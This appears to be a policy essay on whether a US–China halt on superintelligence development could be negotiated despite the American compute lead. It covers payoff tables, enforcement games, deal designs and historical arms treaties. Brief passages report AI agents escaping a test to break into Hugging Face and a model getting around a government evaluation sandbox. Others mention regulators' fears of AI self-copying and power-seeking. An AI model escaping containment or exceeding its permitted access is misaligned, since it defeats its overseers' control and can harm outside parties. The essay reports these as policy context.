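| Risk that the winner loses control | Value of racing with a 95% chance of winning | Value of racing with a 5% chance of winning | Difference the lead makes |
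|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +80 | −280 | 360 |
| 20% | −136 | −424 | 288 |
| 50% | −460 | −640 | 180 |
| 95% | −946 | −964 | 18 |
| 100% | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |

The lead matters in every row except the last. At a 20% risk, both countries should prefer a halt, so the gap no longer determines whether they want one, but it still affects how much each will give up to get it. The leader should give up at most 136 points for a halt, while the follower should give up as many as 424. At a 50% risk, the leader can still demand better terms than the follower, but both would give up a lot for a halt.

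If the halt lasts long enough for scientists to make superintelligence safe and for the follower to catch up, the race then resumes at even odds, which is worth −100 to each country. The leader should accept this if it thinks the present risk is above about 17%, and refuse if it thinks the risk is 10%. A leader that shared the survey's average estimate would be near the borderline, and one that shared the median estimate would refuse.

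These results also assume that losing control is much worse than losing to the other country. One commenter on Tegmark's essay thought the main disagreement was whether loss of control is more dangerous than near-permanent authoritarian rule, and guessed that Amodei considers the authoritarian outcome much more likely. A leading government that rates defeat and loss of control as equally bad, at −300 each, and has a 95% chance of winning should keep racing until the risk of losing control passes 21%. A president who believes Bessent's line that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China pulled ahead may therefore also believe the safety researchers and still want to race.

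### Fear of the other side's AI

Two governments can both call superintelligence dangerous while each thinks that it could manage the danger and its rival could not. Suppose each puts the risk of losing control at 2% if it wins the race and 50% if its rival does. Its own victory is then worth 78 points to it, and its rival's is worth −650. A leader with a 95% chance of winning expects +42 from racing, while the follower expects −614. Both are very worried, but the leader thinks it can prevent the outcome it fears by winning.

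At even odds, racing is worth −286 to each of these countries, and both should want a halt. So the gap matters a lot when each side trusts only its own engineers. In his September essay, Amodei expressed something like this belief from the leading state's side, as he expected Chinese projects to take risks that American companies were trying to avoid.

In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) suggests that Chinese leaders could treat AI that improves itself without human direction as an American problem, because it did not yet look imminent in China. Writing in the magazine UnHerd the day before Xi's September visit to the White House, he imagined Xi answering a request to slow down by telling the Americans that if they were worried their AI was spinning out of control, they should do something about it. Rapley thinks Beijing takes many of AI's dangers more seriously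 than Washington does, including job losses, cyberattacks and political instability. He compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon.

Because of the gap, the leading state reaches each dangerous ability first, so a follower several months behind can ask the leader to halt while the follower continues. If the leader agrees, the follower avoids an American accident and catches up. That position is sensible if the danger is a small accident inside an American company, but not if it is a superintelligence that nobody can control. Such a system would not stay in the United States, and a follower that kept going would reach the same point later.

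Chinese companies have also started to describe self-improving AI as their own goal. jacquesthibs reported in November that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". If these plans succeed, it will be harder for Beijing to tell the US to fix its own runaway AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose deterring governments that do not share the fear. They argue that if the major powers, including the United States, China and Russia, were convinced that they could survive only if nobody built superintelligence, and announced that they would defend themselves against anyone who tried, even a leader who disagreed would probably not defy them. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. MIRI adds that a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and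 cloud services does not need every country to join.

That works against a small holdout. If the unconvinced government is one of the two leading ones, the compute gap determines who can put pressure on whom. A frightened United States could restrict an unconvinced China's access to chips and foreign data centres, as it already partly does, but a frightened China has no comparable way to pressure an unconvinced United States, apart from sabotage and threats of war. A halt is therefore more likely if Washington becomes frightened before Beijing does.

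Their comparison with North Korea is less reassuring than they intend. They point out that North Korea broke international law to build nuclear weapons but has never used them, because it understands that nobody wins a nuclear war. But that understanding didn't stop it from building them, and a government that understood the danger of superintelligence might similarly want to get as close to it as it safely could, to be ready if the halt collapsed. Owning a bomb is clearly different from using one, but nobody knows where the equivalent line is for AI.

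### A shared danger is not a bargain

Friedman objects more generally that Plan A confuses "a shared interest with an incentive-compatible bargain", meaning a deal that each side has a self-interested reason to keep. The United States and China could both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the limits on capability, and who inspects buildings linked to the military. Plan A offers China time to catch up and access to research methods, the two things Washington would find hardest to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

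Friedman also rejects the idea that governments will agree once they understand the danger. He argues that Chinese leaders might understand it and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI in a consortium that exposes their research and limits the Party's power. Inspectors can show whether a country broke a rule, but they cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the rules as leaders and relative power change. He reports that Plan A's own team estimated a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

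The footrace numbers partly support this objection. At a 20% risk, both countries should prefer many possible halts to a race, but some are much better for the leader and others much better for the follower, so each side may hold out for its favourite while development continues. Fear does widen the range of acceptable deals, though. A government that expects certain death from a race would accept foreign inspectors, second place and most of the other things Friedman lists. His objection is therefore less forceful for the governments Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind than for those that are only moderately afraid.

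### A threat that nobody would carry out

Fear can also make a halt harder to enforce. In the game modeled in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a halt relies on the threat to restart development to deter a breakout. The chance of catastrophe in a race is 40% in the main version of the game, but 80% in Gan's simulation of the takeoff, compared with 2.3% for a 36-month halt. When he uses the simulated risks in the game, the halt cannot be enforced for the first six months.

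A country that has just found a secret programme abroad can either race or keep waiting. Racing is worth (1 − risk) × 3 − 0.8 to it, where 3 is the value of survival plus half of the control over the future, and 0.8 is the cost of development. Waiting means giving up control, so it is worth (1 − risk) × 1 − 0.2.

1. At an 80% risk, restarting is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8, which is −0.2.
2. Waiting is worth at least 0.2 × 1 − 0.2, which is 0, and more if one country racing alone is less dangerous than two.
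3. The country therefore does better to keep waiting after it finds the breakout. Its rival knows this and has no reason to fear the inspectors, however many there are.

Restarting is worthwhile only if the risk from a race is below 70%, and that threshold is lower if two racing countries are more dangerous than one. Both countries continue their safety research during the halt, which gradually makes a race more survivable. In Gan's simulation, the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. Inspectors can deter a breakout from then until month 10.4, after which the halt is no longer worth the monitoring it requires.

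The halt ends much earlier in this version of the game than in the main one, where it lasts until month 18.9. Growing compute shortens the response window in both versions, but here safety research also weakens the halt over time, because the safer a race becomes, the less a country gains by avoiding one. This effect can be strong. In Gan's milder scenario, where full-speed development carries a 25% risk of catastrophe and a race carries 28%, the restart threat is believable from the first day, but the halt lasts only until month 0.1. At half the monitoring cost, it lasts until month 5.3.

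The two countries would still have to get through the first six months, and Gan's game offers no way to do that. The MIRI draft does, because it would let members respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage. Those threats also have credibility problems between nuclear powers, but carrying them out would not require a government to restart the dangerous AI work it fears most.

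Gan's payoffs also show when enforcement becomes unnecessary. With a 2.3% risk, a halt is worth 2.73 to each country before monitoring costs. An unanswered breakout is worth (1 − risk) × 5 − 0.8, which is less than 2.73 if the cheating country puts its own risk above about 29%. A government that afraid would keep to the halt even if it were certain of not being caught. This puts a number on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim. The threshold is well short of certainty, but it is well above the average estimate in the survey of AI researchers, and it applies to the risk a government sees in its own programme, which is the programme it is most likely to trust.

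### How afraid is Beijing?

Chinese regulators took up loss of control earlier than many Western accounts suggest. They first described the danger in a September 2024 AI safety framework, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. They wrote that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. A year later they added the possibility of a sudden large "leap" in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a governance principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website connected that principle to threats to human survival. In May 2026, guidelines for AI agents listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk and said users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

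Xi himself raised loss of control at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him as saying that, with AI advancing at "a staggering speed", governments must constantly refine measures "to forestall loss of control". China experts in DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University series, considered the explicit reference to loss of control new. They warned that "controllable", a word Chinese officials have used about AI for years, can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. In the official text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi next opposes "overstretching" national security, a complaint Beijing often makes about American chip controls.

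MIRI's memo collects many such statements, going back to a 2023 speech in which China's ambassador to the United Nations compared uncontrolled AI to "a runaway wild horse" and wanted humans to be able to press a stop button. MIRI wants a halt and chose the quotations to encourage its readers, but none of the government statements in the memo proposes a halt.

Other officials rank the dangers differently. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI risks on 13 September, just as the argument over Amodei's proposal began. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, points out that the essay does not mention human extinction. Chen's main concern was social stability, which deepfakes and influence operations could damage, followed by cyberattacks. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, adds that one of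 the six risks Chen listed was to the political regime's security. He also named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to China's critical infrastructure. This fear of capable AI that others control gives China a reason to catch up.

The strongest official language came in the November *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion, which warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations. Sheehan, the Carnegie expert, called it the strongest statement on existential risk in an outlet that authoritative, according to jacquesthibs. In February, a People's Daily commentator had already interviewed Zeng Yi about the dangers of superintelligence, for an article that China's state press headlined "Better slow than sorry" (China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026)).

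All this is good evidence that Chinese officials consider loss of control possible and have started to plan for it, but not that they think it nearly certain. Their rules tell developers to find, block and recover from an agent's misbehaviour, which makes sense only if developers can do so. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, from the Singapore broadcaster CNA (2026), sums up the prevailing view as "a powerful but governable technology". Smith thinks neither the sceptics in the AI safety debate nor China is "properly scared" yet.

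### One break-in, several lessons

The July attack on Hugging Face is the closest thing to a shared warning, because AI agents escaped a test and broke into a real company. Amodei gives it as one of his reasons for wanting a slowdown. In China, it gave developers a good example for their existing argument that open models help defenders. Hugging Face said it had analysed the break-in with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because American models with tighter restrictions were less helpful.

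A Chinese model soon escaped too. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the sandbox, or sealed test environment, in which the UK's AI Security Institute was examining it. The incident was much less serious because nobody was attacked, but it weakens any claim that runaway AI is an American problem. The first serious accident caused by a Chinese system would better show whether Beijing fears its own AI or only foreign AI.

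Trump was less worried than Xi, at least in public. On 24 September, before their meeting, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Two days later, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports, he compared warnings about AI to the "hoaxes" of global warming and Russian election interference. He said that people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress, and that he would rather not integrate the two countries' efforts because "we're leading by a lot".

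Trump's remarks are the clearest public evidence that the gap still matters. He did not accept the danger, so the US lead decided the question for him. American researchers who put the risk above 10% were working for companies that he could regulate and had decided not to slow down. Eight weeks later, after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails". Around the same time, he said of superintelligence that "it may be too super".

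## Can the terms of a deal make up for the gap?

A president who thinks the United States has a large lead will want to know what a halt would do to it. Some designs would freeze the lead, as people on both sides of the argument often assume, but others would let China catch up. Negotiators can also add terms that compensate whichever country gives up more.

### Freeze, ceiling or slow climb

The simplest halt bans all new frontier training and lets each country keep the models it has. Although the rule is the same for both, the United States has better models and would keep its lead without having to defend it. It could also run about ten times as many copies of its models as China, because it has roughly ten times the compute. China would object to being stuck in second place, and Americans who expect their lead to grow would object too.

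A common ceiling lets both countries develop AI up to the same level, for example that of the best American model on the day of signing. American companies would stop at once, while Chinese companies would continue until they caught up. This is the "enforced tie" that Astral Codex Ten thinks Beijing would welcome. The United States would still have more compute, so it could serve more users and would restart faster if the deal collapsed. Critics in Washington would say that Americans had stopped while their rivals kept developing AI. A ceiling is also harder to police than a ban, because inspectors would have to distinguish a Chinese training run that catches up from one that exceeds the ceiling.

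Under Plan A, both countries slowly raise the ceiling together after the first halt and publish their research. Kokotajlo told Axios that AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a finished model. The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author works for the evaluation group METR, explains that outsiders could see almost anything a company's researchers could see and run the same experiments.

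China gains most from this, since its companies get American methods for nothing. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this is "a serious concession to China" and one reason China might sign. In his view, the United States gives up its lead in methods but not in compute, where the deal would lock in part of the lead. That part is fairly small, since the American advantage would shrink from ten to one to less than two to one by 2040.

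American companies would lose their trade secrets under Plan A, so they would probably fight it harder than anyone else. The two governments would also have to agree on how fast to advance AI capabilities. A critic of the AI Futures Project points out that Plan A has no procedure for this. In the Plan A scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after release, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents shout at each other until Xi agrees. The critic suspects that any formal procedure acceptable to one country would be unacceptable to the other. Kokotajlo replied that even without a formal procedure, Plan A would be much better than the present situation.

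### A seven-month lag, two years later

Suppose China's best model is seven months behind when the countries sign, and the United States has ten times as much compute. Gan's formulas for catch-up time give seven months if China doesn't need to copy anything, and 14 if it relies on copying as heavily as the follower in his main example. Ten months is a reasonable guess for a country with a tenth of the compute. Suppose also that the ceiling in the slow climb rises at half the speed of progress before the deal.

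The table shows where each country's best model would be after two years. The unit is a month of progress at the old speed, and zero is the best American model on the day of signing.

| Design | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 0 | −7 | 7 |
| Common ceiling | 0 | 0, from about the tenth month | none |
| Slow climb with open research | +12 | +10 to +12 | 0 to 2 |

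In the slow climb, Chinese companies learn each new method when American companies do, but a very large training run takes them about 16 weeks instead of 11 days. If both start training whenever the ceiling rises, the Chinese model arrives more than three months later. In that time, the ceiling rises by less than two months of progress at the old pace. The two sides could remove this gap by releasing their models on an agreed date.

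Measured in the usual way, the lag under a freeze would grow to 31 months after two years, although neither country's models had changed.

If the deal collapsed at that point, the United States would restart with a seven-month lead and ten times China's compute under a freeze. Under a common ceiling or a slow climb, it would have only the compute advantage, and after a slow climb both countries would also be a year closer to superintelligence.

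### One limit for both countries

The MIRI draft bans any new training run above 10^24 operations. The limit is the same for both countries, but it would restrict the United States more than China. At half capacity, a country with the equivalent of a million H100s would reach it in about 17 minutes, and one with 100,000 in under three hours. Without the limit, a three-month run would use about 8 × 10^27 operations in the first country and 8 × 10^26 in the second. The limit therefore cuts the leader's largest run by a factor of nearly 8,000 and the follower's by nearly 800, leaving the two equal.

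The leader could still do ten times as many small runs. But the draft also bans research on better training methods, which removes much of the reason to do them.

Limiting the share of compute that each country uses for research and training would preserve the American advantage. Kokotajlo suggested to 80,000 Hours that the United States could require its AI companies to use 80% of their compute for customers and 20% for research and training, down from perhaps half now. He proposed this as a domestic rule. If both countries adopted it, research compute in the example would fall from 500,000 H100s to 200,000 in one country and from 50,000 to 20,000 in the other, so the ratio would still be ten to one. American negotiators should therefore prefer a limit on shares, while Chinese negotiators should prefer an absolute limit.

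The MIRI draft would not let China catch up, however, because it caps training compute below what both countries have already used. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted number of operations, and training Grok 4 took perhaps 500 times. Since existing models would stay in use, the draft would in practice preserve the current ranking at the frontier. If training efficiency somehow kept improving threefold a year despite the research ban, a legal training run could match R1 after about 15 months but would need more than five years to match Grok 4.

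Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, but they say that negotiators could change them. Raising the limit to the American level would give China room to catch up, but would also allow every other member to train much stronger models. It would be safer to let only China make a few larger training runs, under inspection, before the ordinary limit applied to it too.

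### Who should compensate whom?

In the footrace calculation with no risk of losing control, China should compensate the United States for a halt, although people usually discuss compensation going the other way. A leader with a 95% chance of winning expects +80 points from racing, and its rival expects −280. A halt worth 0 to both would leave the leader 80 points worse off and the rival 280 points better off, so both would gain if China gave the United States between 80 and 280 points in compensation. A promise to accept less compute for as long as the deal lasts, as in Plan A, would be compensation of this kind.

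If the race is closer and Beijing sees a halt as a trap, the United States would instead have to compensate China. Suppose China puts its chance of winning at 40%, which makes racing worth −140 to it, and values a halt at −200. It would then need 60 points of compensation to sign. The United States, with a 60% chance of winning, expects −60 from racing and gains 60 by stopping, which is just enough to compensate China.

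Sharing the economic gains from AI would help by making it less bad to lose. Roussel and colleagues find that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. If the loser could count on half of what the winner gets, their formulas imply that the minimum harm from a catastrophe at which the trailing state would keep to a pause falls from 2.79 to 0.89 at a gap of 0.1, and from 3.56 to 1.28 at a gap of 0.2. This applies to the pause they model, in which somebody still reaches superintelligence, and it requires the loser to believe that a country with a decisive advantage will keep sharing.

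### Chips and access to models

China has already asked for looser chip controls, and the Trump administration has negotiated over them, though Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China (2025) that strong controls "should not be up for negotiation". In August 2025 the administration let Nvidia and AMD sell some advanced chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, which, as Fortune (2025) put it, turned the controls into "something like a bargaining chip". In December it offered more powerful chips for 25%, according to *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD.

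A rule issued in January 2026 limits China's purchases of each type of chip to half the number that American buyers have bought. CNAS (2026) estimated that this would let China buy up to 850,000 H200s, since Nvidia had sold about two million, perhaps 85% of them in the United States. Including AMD chips, its estimate was the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* estimates that sales could reach two million.

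Even the lower figure is about as much processing power as Epoch AI expected from Huawei in 2026. Permission to buy these chips is therefore worth a lot to China, although it would not close the gap by itself. But the United States has been selling this permission in exchange for money rather than restraint in AI, and each sale leaves it with less to offer in a treaty. FDD also notes reports that Beijing would limit purchases of some of the chips, so China may value them less than American negotiators assume.

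Anthropic wants chip export controls tightened. Kokotajlo would either enforce them properly or repeal them, because poorly enforced controls encourage smuggling. If China wanted a halt but did not know where its smuggled chips were, it could not prove it was complying. Legal sales with a register of where each chip goes would avoid that problem, so a deal could trade chips for better inspection.

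Access to American models would be easier to withdraw than chips. During a halt, American companies could let people in China use their models over the internet, either the best existing ones or the previous generation, as in Scher and Thiergart's scenario. This would remove much of the gap in everyday use. But Chinese companies could train their own models on the American models' answers. Beijing would also depend on a service that Washington could switch off, as it briefly did with two Anthropic models in June.

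### Paying with knowledge

A concession that the leader can withdraw protects the leader but gives the follower little assurance. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 Centre for the Governance of AI draft by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, models this problem. The paper is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries without nuclear weapons use civilian nuclear technology.

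In the model, two states collect units of basic AI knowledge. When both have a unit, they split its value, and when only the leader has it, the leader gets all of it. Research lowers a state's payoff by 1 point a period and may produce a discovery or an accident that harms both states. Any discovery at the frontier may turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race, rewards the state that found it and harms the other in every later period. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries it will take to reach transformative AI.

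The states can race or make a deal. Under the deal, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both race from then on.

In the main example, a unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 points a period, a researching state makes a discovery 40% of the time, and its accidents lower each state's payoff by 0.25 points a period on average. The winner gains 1 point a period and the loser loses 4.

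- The laggard saves 1.25 points a period in research costs and accidents. Its knowledge grows as fast, on average, as it would from its own research, but it gives up any chance of finishing first.
- The leader gives up 0.45 points a period for every unit it shares. In return it is certain to finish first and avoids the laggard's accidents.

If the gap is one unit, the laggard refuses because it has a good chance of overtaking. If the gap is three or more, the leader refuses because it will probably win anyway. Both accept only when the gap is two, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. Higher stakes can make a deal possible. If the loser's penalty is only 1 point a period instead of 4, no gap leads to a deal, because the leader doesn't fear losing a race enough to accept one.

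The effect of the gap also depends on the value of ordinary AI. If that value is low, a wide gap makes restraint easier, because a laggard that is far enough behind gives up, or the leader shares to avoid the laggard's accidents. If it is very high, both states race regardless of the gap. We can't use these results to judge whether a seven-month gap is too small, too large or about right, because a unit of knowledge in the model doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months.

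Stafford and Trager also considered having the leader pay the laggard money. Payments work in some cases where sharing knowledge also works, and in some where sharing knowledge fails. But they can fail because the laggard stops learning while the leader continues, so the gap grows until the laggard's threat to race is empty and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and races while it still has a chance. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to remain a threat. Renting out access to American models would have the same weakness as money, since it teaches the laggard little unless the laggard copies the models' answers.

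The deal can sometimes work without inspectors. In one version of the model, the laggard can do secret research, but it may still prefer to comply if transformative AI is probably far off or accidents would do great harm. In another, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over one unit of them at fixed intervals. That deal can collapse through bad luck, because the laggard can't tell a leader that has found nothing new from one that is cheating.

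The model is hard to apply to a halt mainly because, in the model, only the laggard stops. The leader continues to transformative AI and always has new discoveries to share. Under a halt, the United States would stop too, and would eventually run out of discoveries to share. If it had a seven-month lead and handed over a month's worth of methods every month, it would have nothing left after seven months. It could go on sharing discoveries from the narrower fields that a halt allows, such as medicine, but these would have to be valuable enough to keep China in the agreement.

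### What the leader cannot take back

Anything that helps China catch up also leaves the United States less time to respond to a breakout. Suppose a lead becomes decisive once it equals six months of American progress at full speed. By Gan's rule, a country with a tenth of American compute does research at about 32% of American speed, so it would need about 19 months to build that lead from a level start. If it started seven months behind, it would first need about ten months to catch up, for a total of 29. Giving away the lead in models would therefore shorten the United States' response window by about ten months.

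If chip sales then raised China's compute to a fifth of America's, the window would fall from 19 months to about 13. With equal compute, it would fall to six. A secret programme could go no faster than this, because it would have only the chips that inspectors had missed. Still, these figures suggest that if the United States shares its methods, it should be much more careful about also giving up its lead in compute.

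Open research would offset some of the lost time by making breaches in declared laboratories easier to notice. For a similar reason, Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their progress before releasing a model.

The objection that China could not unlearn American methods is harder to answer. Forethought adds that China would probably keep the latest chip technology even if both sides destroyed their new data centres, and that its industrial strength might then let it win the race. Forethought would consider a Chinese win very bad, but still thinks that Plan A reduces the danger of AI takeover by much more than it increases the danger of Chinese dominance. A reader who thinks the danger of AI takeover is small should reject the trade.

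Friedman recommends starting with narrow obligations and reversible concessions, such as conditional relief from export controls. Sellers could make chip sales partly reversible by building the chips to stop working unless they regularly receive a code, as Plan A proposes for other reasons. But judging by the model, a follower will discount whatever the leader can easily withdraw.

Sharing research in stages would be a compromise. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or release particular discoveries on a schedule. If the United States released its seven-month lead evenly over two years and caught China cheating after six months, it would have given away less than two months of its lead and could keep the rest. The weakness is that China would have nothing more to gain by complying after the last release.

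### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory could give China a reason to stay in the agreement after that. They propose that an American and a Chinese chief executive run it together, and that the two governments have equal control and take equal shares of the profits through taxes. Because the laboratory is meant to stay at the frontier, each government would need to know that the other had no better project elsewhere, but would not have to monitor every weaker model.

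The proposal is for joint development, but it could be combined with a halt. Scher and colleagues suggest that a globally monitored development project could be one of the conditions for ending the halt they propose. If the treaty promised from the start that both countries would own this project equally, China would no longer have to fear that the United States would resume the race with a lead. The joint laboratory could work on safety during the halt, when no rival could lawfully overtake it.

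Equal ownership would be a large concession by the country with ten times the compute. An American official who put the US chance of winning the race at 55% would give up little by accepting a half share, but one who put it at 95% would give up almost half of what looked like a nearly certain victory. The second official would probably agree only if the risk of losing control seemed high.

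## What happened when unequal rivals negotiated earlier arms limits?

In 1946 the United States had a handful of atomic bombs, and no other country had any. A lead like that makes officials reluctant to share a victory. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy that year, and the Soviet Union refused. Governments have also bargained over arms when the gap was narrower, with mixed results.

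| Negotiation | Balance at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Japan's battle fleet was 60 to 70% of the American one | Agreement, until Japan left at the end of 1936 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly | No agreement |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | The United States was ahead overall, the Soviet Union probably ahead in very large bombs | Agreement |
| SALT I, 1972 | About 2,350 Soviet missile launchers to 1,710 American, with more warheads on the American side | Agreement |
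| US–Russian nuclear limits and China | A few hundred Chinese warheads to several thousand each for the others | China refuses to join |

### The American monopoly

Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to a United Nations commission in June 1946. Under it, an international authority would control atomic energy, and no other country could build a bomb. The United States would give up its own bombs in stages as the authority took over. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons abolished first. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviets argued that the talks could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce everyone else. The commission approved the plan by ten votes to none on 31 December, but the Soviet Union abstained and had a veto in the Security Council, so the plan failed.

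The historian John Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, sees an attempt to freeze the American lead. He points out that because the United States had a head start, a freeze at any moment would have preserved it. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes a growing belief among American officials, including General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, that their country could keep its nuclear monopoly. The Soviets tested a bomb in 1949, much sooner than Groves expected.

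Fairer terms may not have worked. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, an essay on cables from his files, shows that he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, after a scientific adviser warned that Moscow seemed to oppose all verification. The essay treats this as an effort to deny Washington a political advantage while work on the bomb continued. Andrei Gromyko, who had negotiated for the Soviets, concluded 40 years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew Truman would not give up his.

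The gap may have prevented an agreement, or there may have been no deal available even without it. Either way, American officials thought their atomic monopoly would last and Stalin thought he could soon end it, so any treaty that satisfied one side would have looked like a loss to the other.

### Battleships

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were in an expensive race to build capital ships, the largest warships. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop building for ten years, scrap the ships under construction and fix their fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3. The treaty text, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allows 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan.

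The existing fleets had a different ratio. 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), an encyclopedia article, reports that the Japanese delegation put the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147 : 100 : 70.5. Britain had the largest fleet but still accepted parity with the Americans. Many of its ships were becoming obsolete, and it would have ended up third if the race had continued.

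Ships afloat correspond roughly to today's AI models, and the shipyards and money to build more correspond to compute. The country with the most shipyards and money could offer the others a deal, and Britain gave up its lead in ships afloat to get it. This somewhat supports the view that compute is likely to matter more than benchmark scores in determining which country wants a halt.

Japan wanted 70% of American strength, which its navy thought it needed to win a war in the western Pacific. The American navy made a similar calculation and insisted on 60%. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's messages, and NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) credits them with helping push Japan to its minimum position, although some of the translations arrived too late to help much.

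Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato, accepted 60% in return for a ban on new fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands. Hughes gave up little by agreeing to the ban, because he did not expect Congress to pay for large bases in Guam and the Philippines. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that the exchange gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. Kato also saw that a treaty would shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The wide gap in building capacity helped the negotiations because the weaker side expected the gap to grow, and the stronger side could give up something it did not much want.

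The ratio held for about 14 years. On 29 December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty and demanded a "common upper limit" for all navies. Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, replied that countries with different defensive needs should have equal security, which did not require equal fleets. The other powers refused the common limit, and Japan left the London naval conference in January 1936. It then secretly built the Yamato class, the most powerful battleships in the world when they entered service.

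Historians can blame the treaty's collapse on the ratio or on Japanese politics. The Japanese government complained openly of its "inferior ratio", and naval officers had protested against it since 1921. According to The National Interest, the treaty served Japan well, and militarists who wanted an arms race destroyed it. In February 1936 rebel soldiers murdered the finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, who opposed large increases in military spending. The two explanations are compatible, because second place was a good bargain for Kato's government but gave his opponents a grievance they could use for as long as the treaty lasted. A Chinese government that signed an AI freeze would take a similar risk at home.

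### Nuclear tests

The test ban followed an earlier halt that failed. At the end of October 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a treaty. The halt lasted nearly three years without inspections (Kimball and Boese 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*), but the talks got stuck on verification. France, which was outside the arrangement, tested its first bomb in 1960. Moscow resumed testing in 1961, Washington followed, and in 1962 the four nuclear powers conducted a record 178 tests.

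In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister proposed banning only nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, but Moscow refused. In July 1963 Khrushchev suggested a similar ban that also covered tests under water and in space, and negotiators finished it in ten days. He had earlier offered to accept two or three inspections as part of a complete ban, but Washington wanted more. He soon withdrew the offer because he thought inspectors would spy, whatever the Americans promised.

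There are at least three explanations for the change of mind:

- McGuire stresses the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the two countries came close to nuclear war. He writes that their nuclear negotiations had achieved nothing substantive before it, and that they signed the test ban and a hotline agreement nine months later. The three-year moratorium is a partial exception.
- Maurer says that the Soviets signed only once they had caught up in atmospheric testing.
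- Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, connects the ban to Germany. It made a West German bomb much harder to develop, which Moscow badly wanted, and after Cuba Khrushchev had given up on getting his way in Berlin by confrontation.

All three changes took place between the refusal and the signature, so the dates cannot show which one mattered most.

The balance also depended on the measure used. The United States was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Kennedy told the West German chancellor in 1962 that the United States had won in Cuba through superior forces. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in the *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) that the Soviets probably knew more about bombs of 10 to 100 megatons and about some effects of nuclear explosions. They called the ban "militarily disadvantageous". Americans had more experience of testing underground, however,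 and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued to the Senate that this meant the ban could increase American superiority.

Kennedy won the military's support for the treaty by promising extensive underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but because of these promises it did little to slow weapons development. Kimball and Boese add that it reduced public pressure for a complete ban, which governments did not finish negotiating until 1996. A deal that stopped AI companies from releasing dangerous models but let them continue development in private could have the same result.

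### Missiles

The Johnson administration discussed a freeze on missiles with Moscow in 1964, while the United States was far ahead, and got nowhere. The Soviets then built missiles very quickly. In 1972 President Nixon signed the SALT I agreements, which took their name from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the limits:

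| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
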